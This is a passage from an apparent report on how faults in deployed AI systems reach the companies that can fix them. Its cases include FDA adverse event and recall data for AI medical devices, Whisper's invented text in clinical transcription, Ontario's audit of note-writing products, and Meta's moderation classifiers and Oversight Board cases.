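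Adverse event reports to the FDA often contain very little information. In 2019 the agency announced the end of a programme that had let manufacturers file quarterly spreadsheets in place of individual reports. But it kept allowing summary reports through exemptions it never made public, according to a study in *The BMJ* described in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026). In 38 per cent of the summary reports, the manufacturer had chosen "insufficient information" as the device problem. Another 11 per cent were wrongly filed as covering a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 events from anyone counting.

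That study covered devices of every kind. Many devices with AI also qualify for a separate, openly announced programme for reporting malfunctions in summary form. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 552 of 903 such devices were eligible.

### Clinical software that is not a device

Much hospital software never enters this system. In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device, including administrative software and some patient records. It also removed software that helps health professionals make decisions, as long as the software does not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace, and professionals can review the basis of each recommendation for themselves so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

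The FDA loosened its reading of these conditions in its January 2026 guidance. In earlier guidance, it expected exempt software to offer a doctor a choice of options. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements on software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions.

The note-writing product in the blood thinner example would probably count as record-keeping. If so, the device rules would not require the hospital to report the patient's bleeding to the product's maker, or the maker to report it to the FDA. A company whose software reads X-rays would have to report a comparable injury, because the duty depends on what the software does rather than how badly an error can hurt someone.

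### Missing details in the reports

Even when a report exists, a reader often cannot tell whether AI contributed to the event. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports about devices with AI for *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*. They judged that AI might have contributed in 108 of them, about a quarter. Another 148, just over a third, contained too little information for them to decide.

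The form is partly responsible. MAUDE's published fields include the lot number, the expiry date and whether a single-use device was reprocessed, but no separate field records the software version or whether a model produced the output in question. Manufacturers choose from a list of problem codes, and the software heading in the international scheme covers both ordinary programs and AI. In about four months of 2026, the code "Computer Software Problem" appeared 11,850 times in reports on devices of all kinds, and "Insufficient Device Problem Information" appeared 17,981 times, according to counts from openFDA, the agency's public data service.

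*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) matched 823 devices with AI to 943 adverse event reports from 2010 to 2023. Reports on these devices lacked basic facts more often than reports on devices in general. The event date was missing from 32 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for all devices, and the reporter's occupation from 30 per cent, compared with 13 per cent. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, although a model's accuracy can vary a good deal between hospitals.

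Two products, one that identifies microbes from patients' samples and a home blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. As with carmakers' crash reports, a high count doesn't show that these products are the most dangerous. Babic and colleagues point out that their manufacturers may simply be more diligent about reporting.

Counting the labels without reading the text can also mislead people into blaming the software for deaths and injuries that the text doesn't attribute to it. Only two of the 943 reports recorded a death. Both involved users of the glucose monitor, and neither report's text gave any sign that the device had contributed. Another report, filed as an injury, described a heart scan analysis that wrongly came back negative for a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer, HeartFlow, traced the error to one of its human analysts.

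A team at Macquarie University in Australia examined the causes of 266 safety events from six years of MAUDE reports, according to the university's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*. Problems acquiring the data the AI needed featured in 82 per cent of the events, and problems with the device, including its algorithm, in only 11 per cent. Mistakes by users were more prominent among the events that harmed patients. These figures may understate the algorithm's part, since a hospital can notice a blurred image much more easily than a model that handles slightly blurred images worse than it should.

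Better forms would not solve a deeper problem, which is that some faults in a model show only across many patients. Suppose a model gives a patient an 80 per cent chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. Babic and colleagues ask whether that is a malfunction. Nobody can tell from one patient, because the model also implied a 20 per cent chance that the patient was healthy. If it gives 80 per cent to each of a hundred patients and only 30 have the disease, something is clearly wrong, but none of those cases would prompt a report on its own. Adverse event reports therefore could not have exposed the weakness of Epic's model, even if hospitals had filed them faithfully.

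Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send the FDA a performance update every three months, noting changes in the training data and in the conditions of use. These updates would suit a model whose accuracy declines gradually as patients change, but manufacturers would need to know how their models perform in hospitals they may have no access to.

### The TruDi Navigation System

Ear, nose and throat surgeons use the TruDi Navigation System to see where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021, Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system, which had been on sale for about three years. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News, examines what followed.

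Before the change, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. In roughly the four years afterwards, it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured. Most of the injury reports allege that the system gave surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were. One patient leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, and in another case the surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, which carries blood to the brain.

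*Detection* was easy in one of the stroke cases and slower in the other. Donna Fernihough's artery allegedly burst during her operation in May 2023, in front of a representative from Acclarent. Erin Ralph had her operation in June 2022 and had already left hospital when it became apparent that she had suffered a stroke. The surgeon in both cases was Marc Dean, who had been a paid consultant to Acclarent since 2014.

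Both patients sued, and their lawsuits contain the most specific claims about the AI. Ralph alleges that the system misled Dean about the position of his instruments. Fernihough alleges that Acclarent wanted AI in the product as a marketing tool, that Dean warned of unresolved problems, and that the company accepted a target of only 80 per cent accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify these claims.

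Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed the system and did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence connects the system or its AI to any injury.

Integra is right about the reports. The FDA warns that they cannot establish the cause of an event and that nobody should use them to judge whether a device's event rate has changed over time, as the comparison of eight reports before the AI with a hundred after it does. The number of reports may have risen because surgeons performed more operations or became more willing to report, especially once patients sued. The agency also sometimes receives several reports of one incident. By law, filing a report is not an admission that the company's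 device caused the harm, which presumably makes companies more willing to file.

A jump from eight reports to a hundred is still a good reason to investigate. But the cause is also uncertain because most of the injury reports concern the displayed position of the instruments, which the machine learning may not influence. According to Acclarent, the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon picks. If it does not influence the display, the system could have shown the wrong position without any fault in the model. An investigator would need to establish whether it does and, if so, how.

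Comparing a record of what the system showed the surgeon with scans showing where the injury was could settle the matter. An engineer could also run the data from each operation through the pre-2021 software and see whether the displayed position changed, much as Uber replayed the Tempe crash. Some relevant evidence has reached the courts. In court, Ralph's lawyer argued from the surgeon's records that Dean did not realise how close he was to the carotid artery. But a protective order keeps those records, along with material supporting Fernihough's claims, from the public, so other manufacturers cannot learn from them.

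*Delivery* is the only step that has clearly worked. Acclarent knows about the alleged failures, whether from reports, the lawsuits or its own representative in the operating theatre. But it has received events and accusations with no agreed explanation. Reuters describes no *change* to the model in response, so there is no fix to *check* yet.

In a similar dispute, at least 16 reports alleged that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors, which are implanted under the skin, had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to the way data was displayed and some to "user confusion", but declined to explain each one fully. Medtronic may well be right, but outsiders can't check its conclusions without the data it holds.

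The FDA has fewer people to check such explanations than it used to. Current and former employees told Reuters that one unit that specialised in testing medical AI had about 40 scientists in early 2025 and lost about 15 of them to layoffs and resignations.

### Feedback to manufacturers in Europe

In the EU, health workers and patients may report a suspected serious incident to their national authority, and the Medical Device Regulation requires the authority to ensure that the manufacturer is told without delay. The manufacturer must then either report the incident formally or explain why it thinks no report is required. Britain's medicines and devices regulator also passes on to manufacturers the reports that health staff and the public submit through its Yellow Card scheme. These regulators can therefore have an independent account of the event before the manufacturer responds. The FDA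 often has no such account when a patient has been injured but not killed.

EU law also requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in incidents that are not individually serious. This requirement better fits the way models fail, but it still depends on people noticing the incidents.

Manufacturers report back to hospitals through field safety notices, which describe a problem and what the manufacturer is doing about it. Ren and colleagues searched the notices on regulators' websites in 18 European countries, including Britain, and found 179 about the 903 AI devices in their study. Of these devices, 25 appeared only in the European notices, 36 only in the FDA's MAUDE database and 16 in both. An American hospital that checked only MAUDE would have missed the warnings about the 25 devices with only European notices.

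### Recalls of devices with AI

A recall is better evidence that a device needed fixing than an adverse event report is, because the manufacturer has accepted that it must act. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched the 950 AI devices that the FDA had listed by late 2024 to the agency's recall database and found 182 recalls involving 60 devices. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors.

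Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43 per cent) came within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the share for all devices cleared by the same route. The 43 per cent is a share of recalls, and nearly 97 per cent of the AI devices had no recall in their first year. The difference from other devices may partly reflect how new most of the AI devices are. A device cleared in 2023 could have had an early recall by the time of the study, but not a late one. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the numbers.

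Nearly all the devices had reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route does not require a new trial on patients, and the older device does not have to contain any AI. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for those with it, after adjusting for the type of company, the medical specialty and when the device was cleared.

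Ren and colleagues counted 43 recalled devices among the 903 they studied, fewer than Lee's team counted, but they also found more recalls among devices that lacked clinical evidence.

| Devices | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| With a clinical performance study | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Without one | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |
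| With a MAUDE report or European safety notice | 77 | 21 (27.3%) |
| With neither | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

Two thirds of the recalled devices combined software with hardware. Lee's list of causes includes physical and biochemical hazards, so some of these devices were recalled for reasons unrelated to an AI model. The number of recalled AI devices is therefore a poor measure of how often AI fails.

More surprisingly, Ren and colleagues found neither an adverse event report nor a safety notice for about half of the recalled devices (last row of the table). They matched records by the names of devices and manufacturers, so they may have missed some. Even so, it seems likely that manufacturers often find faults through their own testing or through complaints that never become public reports, much as Waymo found the school bus problem through its own monitoring.

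When Lee and colleagues finished collecting data, 108 of the 182 recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years. The study left out software updates that the manufacturer had not labelled as recalls, so its figures do not include models that companies retrained as routine maintenance.

### Predetermined change control plans

Changing a model in a cleared device can take longer than changing one in a chatbot, because the manufacturer usually needs a new clearance before releasing a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A company that finds a modest fault might reasonably prefer to add a warning to the manual.

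A predetermined change control plan is meant to reduce that burden. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device and, once the FDA has authorised the plan, can make the changes described in it without applying again. Congress gave the agency clear authority over such plans in December 2022, and the FDA finished its guidance on plans for AI two years later. In the plan, the manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each new version, and assesses the benefits and risks.

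Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. A hospital reports that the software missed one on an image from a portable machine, and the company finds that its training data had too few such images. If its plan allows retraining on images from more types of machine, the company can add them, retrain the model and run the tests in the plan. It can then release the new version without waiting for the FDA, but only if the new version passes those tests. The plan could also require a regression test for every failure that hospitals report.

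The plan helps only with findings that the manufacturer foresaw in general terms. Changes must stay within the device's intended use, so if the FDA had cleared the software for adults, the manufacturer could not use the plan to extend it to children. The plan also would not help much if the radiologist had misunderstood what a coloured box on the screen meant, unless the manufacturer had planned for changes to the display. This is a serious limit, because problems with how people used the device were the most common kind that Ren and colleagues found among recalled devices.

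A plan also doesn't require anyone to act. It allows the manufacturer to retrain the model when it chooses, so a company that doubts a hospital's account can leave the model alone. If the company does update the model to reduce a risk to health, it may still have to report the correction to the FDA, even if the plan covers the change. Without that report, hospitals still running the old version might not learn that the update fixes a fault that could hurt their patients.

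## OpenAI's Whisper in medical transcription

Note-writing products for doctors mostly fall outside the American device rules, and their makers often build them on another company's general-purpose speech model. The real case closest to the blood thinner example involves Whisper, a speech-to-text model that OpenAI released in September 2022. Developers can pay to use it on OpenAI's servers, or download it for free and modify their own copy. OpenAI is the model developer, the clinics are the deployers, and between them are product makers such as Nabla, which trained its own speech model from Whisper.

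### How a speech model writes words nobody said

Whisper converts sound into numbers, and a component called the decoder then writes the transcript one piece at a time, choosing each piece based on both the sound and the text so far. The sound mostly determines the next word when someone speaks clearly, but during a pause the decoder relies mostly on what text tended to come next in its training data. Any word it invents then influences the next one, so a small error can grow into a fluent sentence.

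*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a recording in which the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl. When the researchers ran the same recording again, it added an instruction to dip some sticks in egg wash, which is also a reasonable way to continue a recipe.

*The Sound of Silence* (Healy, 2025) relays users' reports that Whisper transcribes complete silence as "Translation by Nancy Qunqar" in Arabic and as a subtitling credit for the broadcaster ZDF in German. Subtitles often include such credits when nobody is speaking, so Whisper probably learned the association from subtitled video.

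In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) looked for the fault in the decoder by disabling its attention heads, the components that select which information to use, one at a time. Three of the 20 heads accounted for over 75 per cent of the text that Whisper invented for recordings of city noise. *Calm-Whisper* reports that retraining those three on recordings without speech cut such inventions by more than 80 per cent without making the model worse at transcribing speech. This finding gives a model developer unusually precise information about which parts of the model to change.

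### The AphasiaBank recordings

Koenecke's team studied how often this happens and to whom. They used nearly 40 hours of interviews from AphasiaBank, a research collection of speech by people with and without aphasia. Aphasia is a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and people who have it tend to pause for longer. The researchers cut the interviews into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each and ran them through OpenAI's hosted version of Whisper once in April 2023 and again in May. They then checked by hand the segments where the two transcripts differed and were longer than what the person had said.

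| | Speakers with aphasia | Speakers without | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segments | 5,335 | 7,805 | 13,140 |
| Segments with invented text, spring 2023 | 92 (1.7%) | 95 (1.2%) | 187 (1.4%) |
| Of those, still with invented text in December 2023 | 9 | 3 | 12 |

The true rate was probably higher, since this method misses any invented text that Whisper repeated word for word. The researchers judged 38 per cent of the transcripts with invented text to be harmful. These included descriptions of violence, made-up names, relationships or illnesses, and text that imitated an authority, for example by directing the reader to a website. In one transcript, Whisper added a drug called "hyperactivated antibiotics" to a speaker's description of being ill.

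Which group had more invented text depends on whether it is counted per hour of audio or per word spoken. Per hour, Whisper invented text about four times for speakers with aphasia and almost six times for the other group. Per thousand words, it did so nearly twice as often for speakers with aphasia, whose segments lasted twice as long on average and contained fewer words. The rate per word seems more relevant to patients, because how much they have to tell the doctor doesn't depend on how quickly they speak.

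Pauses explain part of the pattern. Segments with a larger share of silence were more likely to contain invented text, and aphasia was no longer a statistically significant predictor once the researchers controlled for silence and the number of words. But segments with invented text averaged 29 per cent silence and the others 26 per cent, a difference too small to predict from pauses alone which transcripts would be unreliable.

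Five rival services, including Google's and Amazon's, produced no comparable invented text in the 187 segments. That test favoured the rivals because the researchers had chosen segments where Whisper had failed. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a later and fairer audit by the same team, compared six services on a wider set of AphasiaBank recordings and again found invented text only in Whisper's transcripts. It confirmed 56 cases, 53 of them from speakers with aphasia. The transcripts date from October 2023, so they are not evidence about the models OpenAI sells now.

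By December 2023 the hosted Whisper had improved a lot. It still produced invented text for only 12 of the 187 segments, whereas in the two spring runs the same segments had failed 312 times out of 374. Some segments may have passed in December by luck, since Whisper's output varies from run to run, but luck cannot account for most of the drop.

### Medical use and the erased recordings

The AphasiaBank speakers were retelling fairy tales and describing pictures, not attending medical appointments. The link to medicine came in October 2024, when the Associated Press published *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024). It reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using Nabla's product, which had transcribed an estimated seven million visits. Schellmann had also worked on the AphasiaBank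 study.

The engineers and researchers they interviewed described a problem that seems much worse than a rate of 1.4 per cent. One found invented text in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings, and another found it in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts. These figures are more compatible with that rate than they look. In the AphasiaBank recordings, 187 segments had invented text in nearly 40 hours of audio, or about one every 13 minutes. At that rate, most transcripts of hour-long meetings would contain at least one invention.

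Burke and Schellmann did not identify any patient injured by an invented passage. They noted that the effects are hard to discover because appointments are confidential. Nabla's product also erased the original audio, for what its chief technology officer, Martin Raison, called "data safety reasons".

In a fuller reply two days later, Nabla (2024) said clinicians had overwhelmingly told the company that storing every recording by default would raise more ethical and privacy problems than it would solve. Nabla would keep an appointment's audio if the clinician opted in, the employer's policy allowed it and the patient consented. Privacy is a serious concern. Burke and Schellmann spoke to a California legislator, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had refused to sign a form letting her child's health network share the audio of an appointment with technology companies.

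But erasing the recording removes the only evidence that can show whether the speech model was at fault. Suppose a note wrongly tells a patient to continue a blood thinner. The surgeon may have misspoken, the speech model may have invented the instruction, or a second model may have introduced it when turning the transcript into a note. An investigator can detect an error by the second model by comparing the transcript with the note. But only the audio can show whether the surgeon misspoke or the speech model invented the instruction, and the speech model's developer has something to fix only in the latter case. An engineer would also need the audio to turn the incident into a regression test.

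Nabla's own safeguards have the same gap. Its software splits each note into facts and checks them against the transcript and the patient information it has. This should catch much of what the note-writing model makes up, but a sentence the speech model invented is already in the transcript, so the check may confirm it. The remaining safeguard is the clinician's memory, and Nabla points out that clinicians review the note soon after the visit, when they remember it well. That helps with an error noticed the same afternoon, but not with a later complaint, by which time the clinician can no longer opt in to storage.

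William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told the Associated Press why he objected: "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." A hospital could partly address both concerns by keeping recordings on its own systems for a few weeks and letting the product maker hear one only when someone questions a note.

### Nabla's test and OpenAI's reply

Nabla also disputed that the finding applied to it. Because it knew of Whisper's weaknesses, the company had spent three years and $5 million collecting and annotating 7,000 hours of medical conversations, which it used to train its own model from Whisper. Health-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2024), a newsletter from a security group for the health sector, agreed that one could not simply assume the adapted model had Whisper's faults.

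On 30 October 2024 Nabla, the product maker, published a post saying that it had run the study's 187 samples through its own model and that human reviewers who went through the output three times found no invented text. Nabla had used an outside finding as a regression test within days of the news story, which is rare among the cases here. The result is weaker than it sounds because five other services had passed the same test, and by December 2023 Whisper itself failed on only 12 of the 187 samples. The recordings were also chosen because Whisper had failed on them, so they cannot reveal new faults that Nabla's training may have added. Nabla said it was working to publish the code for the test, but had not added it to the post by May 2026.

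In the same week, the company said it had processed nine million visits and that users had never reported hallucination as a significant issue. This offers only modest reassurance, because clinicians can report only the hallucinations they notice, and most had no recording to check.

Clinicians send their reports to Nabla, whose teams monitor a feedback tool in the product. Nabla also uses clinicians' edits to improve its models. The company does not describe passing errors on to OpenAI, and it has little reason to do so. Nabla's model has diverged from Whisper, so OpenAI could not correct a fault in it, and Nabla can retrain the model itself.

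OpenAI learned of the problem from researchers and reporters. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company appreciated the findings and incorporates feedback in model updates. Fox's *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say* includes a longer statement from the company. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit paying customers of the hosted version from using it in "certain high-stakes decision-making contexts", but the documentation for the downloadable version only recommends against use in high-risk domains. It is debatable whether writing a medical note counts as making a decision under the usage policies.

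### OpenAI's later transcription models

Koenecke's team measured the first improvement in December 2023, before they published, so publication cannot have caused it. They attributed it to updates that OpenAI made in late November. The only change they could point to in the public code was an option to skip stretches of silence, which they had not switched on, so something else improved their results, and OpenAI has not explained what.

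In March 2025 OpenAI released two replacements for Whisper, gpt-4o-transcribe and a smaller version. OpenAI's *Introducing next-generation audio models in the API* (2025) credits heavy use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its outputs, with reducing hallucination, but gives no figure for the reduction. Its charts show word error rate, the standard measure of accuracy, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

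Word error rate is nearly useless for detecting invented text. Ten invented words in a 2,000-word appointment add only half a percentage point to the rate, even if they describe a drug the patient never took. The rate can't be calculated for a silent recording, because it is divided by the number of words spoken, which is zero.

OpenAI published a more relevant test in December 2025. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) describes a test of a new version of the smaller model on background noise and speech with gaps, including silence. The new version produced about 90 per cent fewer hallucinations than Whisper v2 and about 70 per cent fewer than the earlier GPT-4o transcription models. These figures imply that the earlier models already hallucinated roughly two thirds less than Whisper. This is good evidence of a real change, but OpenAI ran the test itself and did not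 publish how often any of the models hallucinated.

OpenAI released another generation of transcription models in July 2026. OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) advises customers to run the same recordings through the old and new models and to check medication names and empty audio. The new models accept a list of keywords that the speakers are likely to use, and OpenAI warns customers to check that the transcript doesn't include listed words nobody said. A clinic's product could list common drugs to help the model recognise their names, but the list could also cause the model to put the wrong drug in a note.

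The Decoder's *GPT-Transcribe improves on its predecessor but can't catch ElevenLabs, Google or Mistral* reports an independent ranking of GPT-Transcribe by word error rate, which does not measure OpenAI's progress in reducing invented text.

The only documented link between the researchers' finding and these developments is OpenAI's thanks and its general remark about feedback. None of the three publications about the new models mentions the study or the Associated Press, and OpenAI had received many other complaints, including those on Whisper's discussion pages. The test built around silence and noise does address the weakness that Koenecke's team described. The accumulated complaints probably influenced OpenAI's priorities, but the evidence that the study in particular did so is only that these developments came after it.

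The newer models don't fix the copies of Whisper that people have already downloaded. In a single month of 2024, people downloaded one version more than 4.2 million times from a popular site for sharing models. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Whisper large-v3, one of the downloadable versions, wrote text for 87 per cent of a set of recordings without speech. Adjusting the model's internal signals as it ran reduced this to 27 per cent, but made it slightly less accurate on speech. In an earlier test of large-v3 on different recordings, cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), the figure was 40 per cent. Both tests show that the fault is still there, but they don't measure the error rate in medical appointments,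 where somebody is talking most of the time.

Other developers have trained models on Whisper's transcripts, and *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) warns that this can spread Whisper's defects, though one such model, Distil-Whisper, reportedly invents less text than Whisper on long recordings. OpenAI also still offers the hosted Whisper, and tells customers who need ready-made subtitle files to keep using it.

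### Official reviews in Ontario and England

The most detailed official test of note-writing products comes from Canada. Ontario's procurement agency, Supply Ontario, approved 20 companies to sell them to doctors and other clinicians. It had sent every bidder the same two simulated appointments, and medical professionals had compared the resulting notes with the recordings. Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports what they found in the notes from the approved companies:

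- Nine products invented content, such as a referral for therapy or a statement that the clinician had found no masses.
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes.

Two recordings per product are enough to show that these errors were common among products the province then approved, but too few to estimate how often any one product fails in practice. Note accuracy counted for 4 per cent of a bidder's score, and a presence in Ontario counted for 30 per cent. There was no minimum mark for accuracy, so a company could have scored zero on it and still won approval.

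The responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, replied that practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). Ontario's guidelines tell doctors to review the notes, but the software did not have to make them confirm that they had. Doctors are also more likely to notice a wrong drug than a missing detail, since nothing on the page points to an omission. The auditor recommended mandatory confirmation, as well as live demonstrations and more weight for accuracy in future purchases.

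Simulated appointments avoid the problem of erased audio. No patient's privacy is at stake, so Supply Ontario could keep the recordings indefinitely and run them through every new version of every product. During the bidding, however, companies produced their notes without evaluators watching and signed a statement that they had not edited the notes.

NHS England took a different approach in April 2025, when it told health services to use only note-writing products registered with the medicines and devices regulator as Class I medical devices, the lowest risk class. If a product records the wrong drug, registration gives the hospital an official route for reporting the error to the manufacturer. The manufacturer would then have to decide whether the fault lay in its own software or in a model it had bought, and whether to tell the model's developer.

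Ontario's auditor addressed the recommendations about these products to Supply Ontario and counted errors by vendor, without naming the models the products used. If several of the 12 products that recorded the wrong drug used the same speech model, its developer could not learn that from the audit.

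## Meta's moderation classifiers

Meta runs Facebook and Instagram, which it owns, trains the classifiers that look for forbidden posts and removes the posts, so it is model developer, product maker and deployer. Users can report a mistaken removal to Meta by pressing a button, whereas a hospital that finds a mistake in an AI-written note may have no way of telling the company that trained the model. Whenever a user wins an appeal against an automated removal, Meta learns of a specific mistake by its software and the right answer. Few developers receive so many corrections. Yet Meta left some obvious mistakes in place until an outside body asked about them, and some of its worst failures involved posts it had left up, where there was no removal to appeal against.

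### Classifiers, matching banks and appeals

Meta's classifiers estimate how likely a post is to break a particular rule, based on many earlier posts that human reviewers have marked as allowed or forbidden. Meta's *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, the company's reply in a dispute over one removal, explains that some of its systems queue a suspicious post for a reviewer, while others remove it themselves. Meta says it typically switches on automatic removal only where the software is at least as accurate as its reviewers. That condition is sensible, but software that is accurate on average can still be wrong about nearly every post in a small class.

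Matching looks for copies of images and videos that reviewers have already judged to be forbidden, and involves no such estimate. The software converts each forbidden image or video into a hash, a string of data that serves as a fingerprint, stores it in a bank and looks for the same hash in other posts. Depending on the bank, it may delete a match, cover it with a warning or deliberately leave it alone. It can check posts as people upload them or search those already on the site. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, pointed out that Meta published little about these banks (CDT 2022).

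An appeal can expose an error of either kind. Usually a reviewer looks at the post again, and Meta restores it if the reviewer finds that it broke no rule. Meta then has the post, the software's incorrect decision and the reviewer's correction, which is what engineers need to train a classifier. If they add the post to the training data with the label "allowed", the next version should be a little less likely to remove similar posts. An error in a matching bank can be fixed without training, by deleting the entry.

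Appeals are a skewed sample of the software's errors, though. Many people don't appeal, and a post that the software wrongly leaves up produces no appeal, so Meta may learn of it only if another user reports it. Reviewers' labels can also be wrong. A reviewer who misunderstands a post in the same way as the software did will confirm the mistake, and a later classifier may learn from it.

### A breast cancer post in Brazil

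Meta set up the Oversight Board to review its decisions about individual posts once users have exhausted the company's own appeals. One of the Board's first decisions, *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* (January 2021), concerned an image that a user in Brazil posted on Instagram in October 2020 for Pink October, a breast cancer awareness campaign. The image combined eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered female nipples. The company, then called Facebook, generally prohibited such pictures but explicitly allowed them for breast cancer awareness. A classifier trained to recognise nudity removed the post anyway, without human involvement.

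The user appealed, without success. The company was short of reviewers because of the pandemic and has said that people do not look at every appeal. It learned of the error only after the Board selected the case on 1 December. It then restored the post and asked the Board to drop the case, since the two sides no longer disagreed. The Board refused because the awareness month was long over and a full decision would let it examine how the company used automation.

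The Board and Meta disagreed about the cause. The Board wrote that the software had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer", which appeared in Portuguese at the top of the image, and it recommended better detection of text in images. Meta replied that its models already took such text into account, but that it could not set them to allow anything that mentioned breast cancer, because some people add those words to forbidden pictures to get them past the software. Meta said the model made a poor prediction because it had few examples to learn from, since posts about breast cancer are very rare on Instagram compared with posts that break the nudity rule.

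Both explanations could be partly right. A model can read the words on an image and still give them too little weight if few allowed posts in its training data contained them. But an engineer needs to know which explanation matters more, because extra training examples do little if the model can't read the words, and there is little to gain from improving text recognition if it already can. Meta promised to improve its image analysis, collect more training examples and use more human review where the software's confidence was low.

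Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* describes what changed after this case, which began with one post. In July 2021, the company introduced better techniques for recognising from text that an Instagram post was about breast cancer. This change fits the Board's diagnosis better than Meta's. In the 30 days from 25 February 2023, it helped send to human reviewers 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed.

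Companies rarely publish figures like this one, which shows that the change was still having an effect a year and a half later. But Meta did not report how many of the 2,500 posts the reviewers allowed, or how many similar posts the software still removed. Users gained little if the reviewers took most of the posts down. It is also unclear whether Meta changed the nudity classifier itself, since a separate check that reads the text and sends the post to a reviewer would produce the same figure.

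The Board had also recommended that Meta continuously audit a representative sample of automated removals. Random sampling finds errors that nobody appeals, and any breast cancer posts it found could have formed a regression test for later versions of the classifier. Meta's published list of replies in the case has no entry for this recommendation. Both proposals came up again in the Oversight Board's *Breast Self Exam* (2024), about a similar post. One more case is little evidence of how often Meta makes this mistake, and nobody outside the company can determine the rate without the audit.

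### One wrong entry in a matching bank

The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) concerns a much simpler error. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the crest of the national police, in which three officers kick and beat a person on the ground. Meta's software removed the post 16 months later, in January 2022, because it matched an image that a reviewer had mistakenly added to a bank for criminal organisations. In that time the post had received three views and no complaints. Meta requires two reviewers to agree before an item is added to such a bank, so this safeguard had also failed.

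The software then wrongly removed other copies of the cartoon. Users appealed against 215 of these removals, and reviewers decided 210 of the appeals, or 98 per cent, in the users' favour. But Meta rejected the appeal from the user whose case reached the Board. It gave a new reason for the removal, incitement to violence, which it later admitted was also wrong.

Meta's own reviewers had therefore concluded 210 times that the cartoon was allowed. Each decision restored one post but left the entry in the bank, where it could go on causing removals. Meta's system for spotting entries with many successful appeals alerted an engineering team at around the time of the removal, but the entry was still in the bank a month later, when the Board raised the case. Meta had detected the problem and had excellent evidence of its cause, but the finding apparently went no further than the engineers, who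 may never have told the people responsible for reviewing the entry, so a finding can evidently fail to reach the right people even inside a single company. After the Board took the case, Meta removed the entry and reversed all the remaining removals and penalties.

Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes the company's plans for other banks. More teams would adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which suspends an entry for another review after a small number of successful appeals, provided that a reasonable share of all appeals succeed. The cartoon would presumably have triggered it early, since 98 per cent of the appeals succeeded. Meta was also testing a tool that uses appeals to find common causes of false matches. Teams running some established banks already identified entries with high appeal rates within 48 hours. But different teams run the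 banks under different rules, and Meta would not promise a single time limit for all of them.

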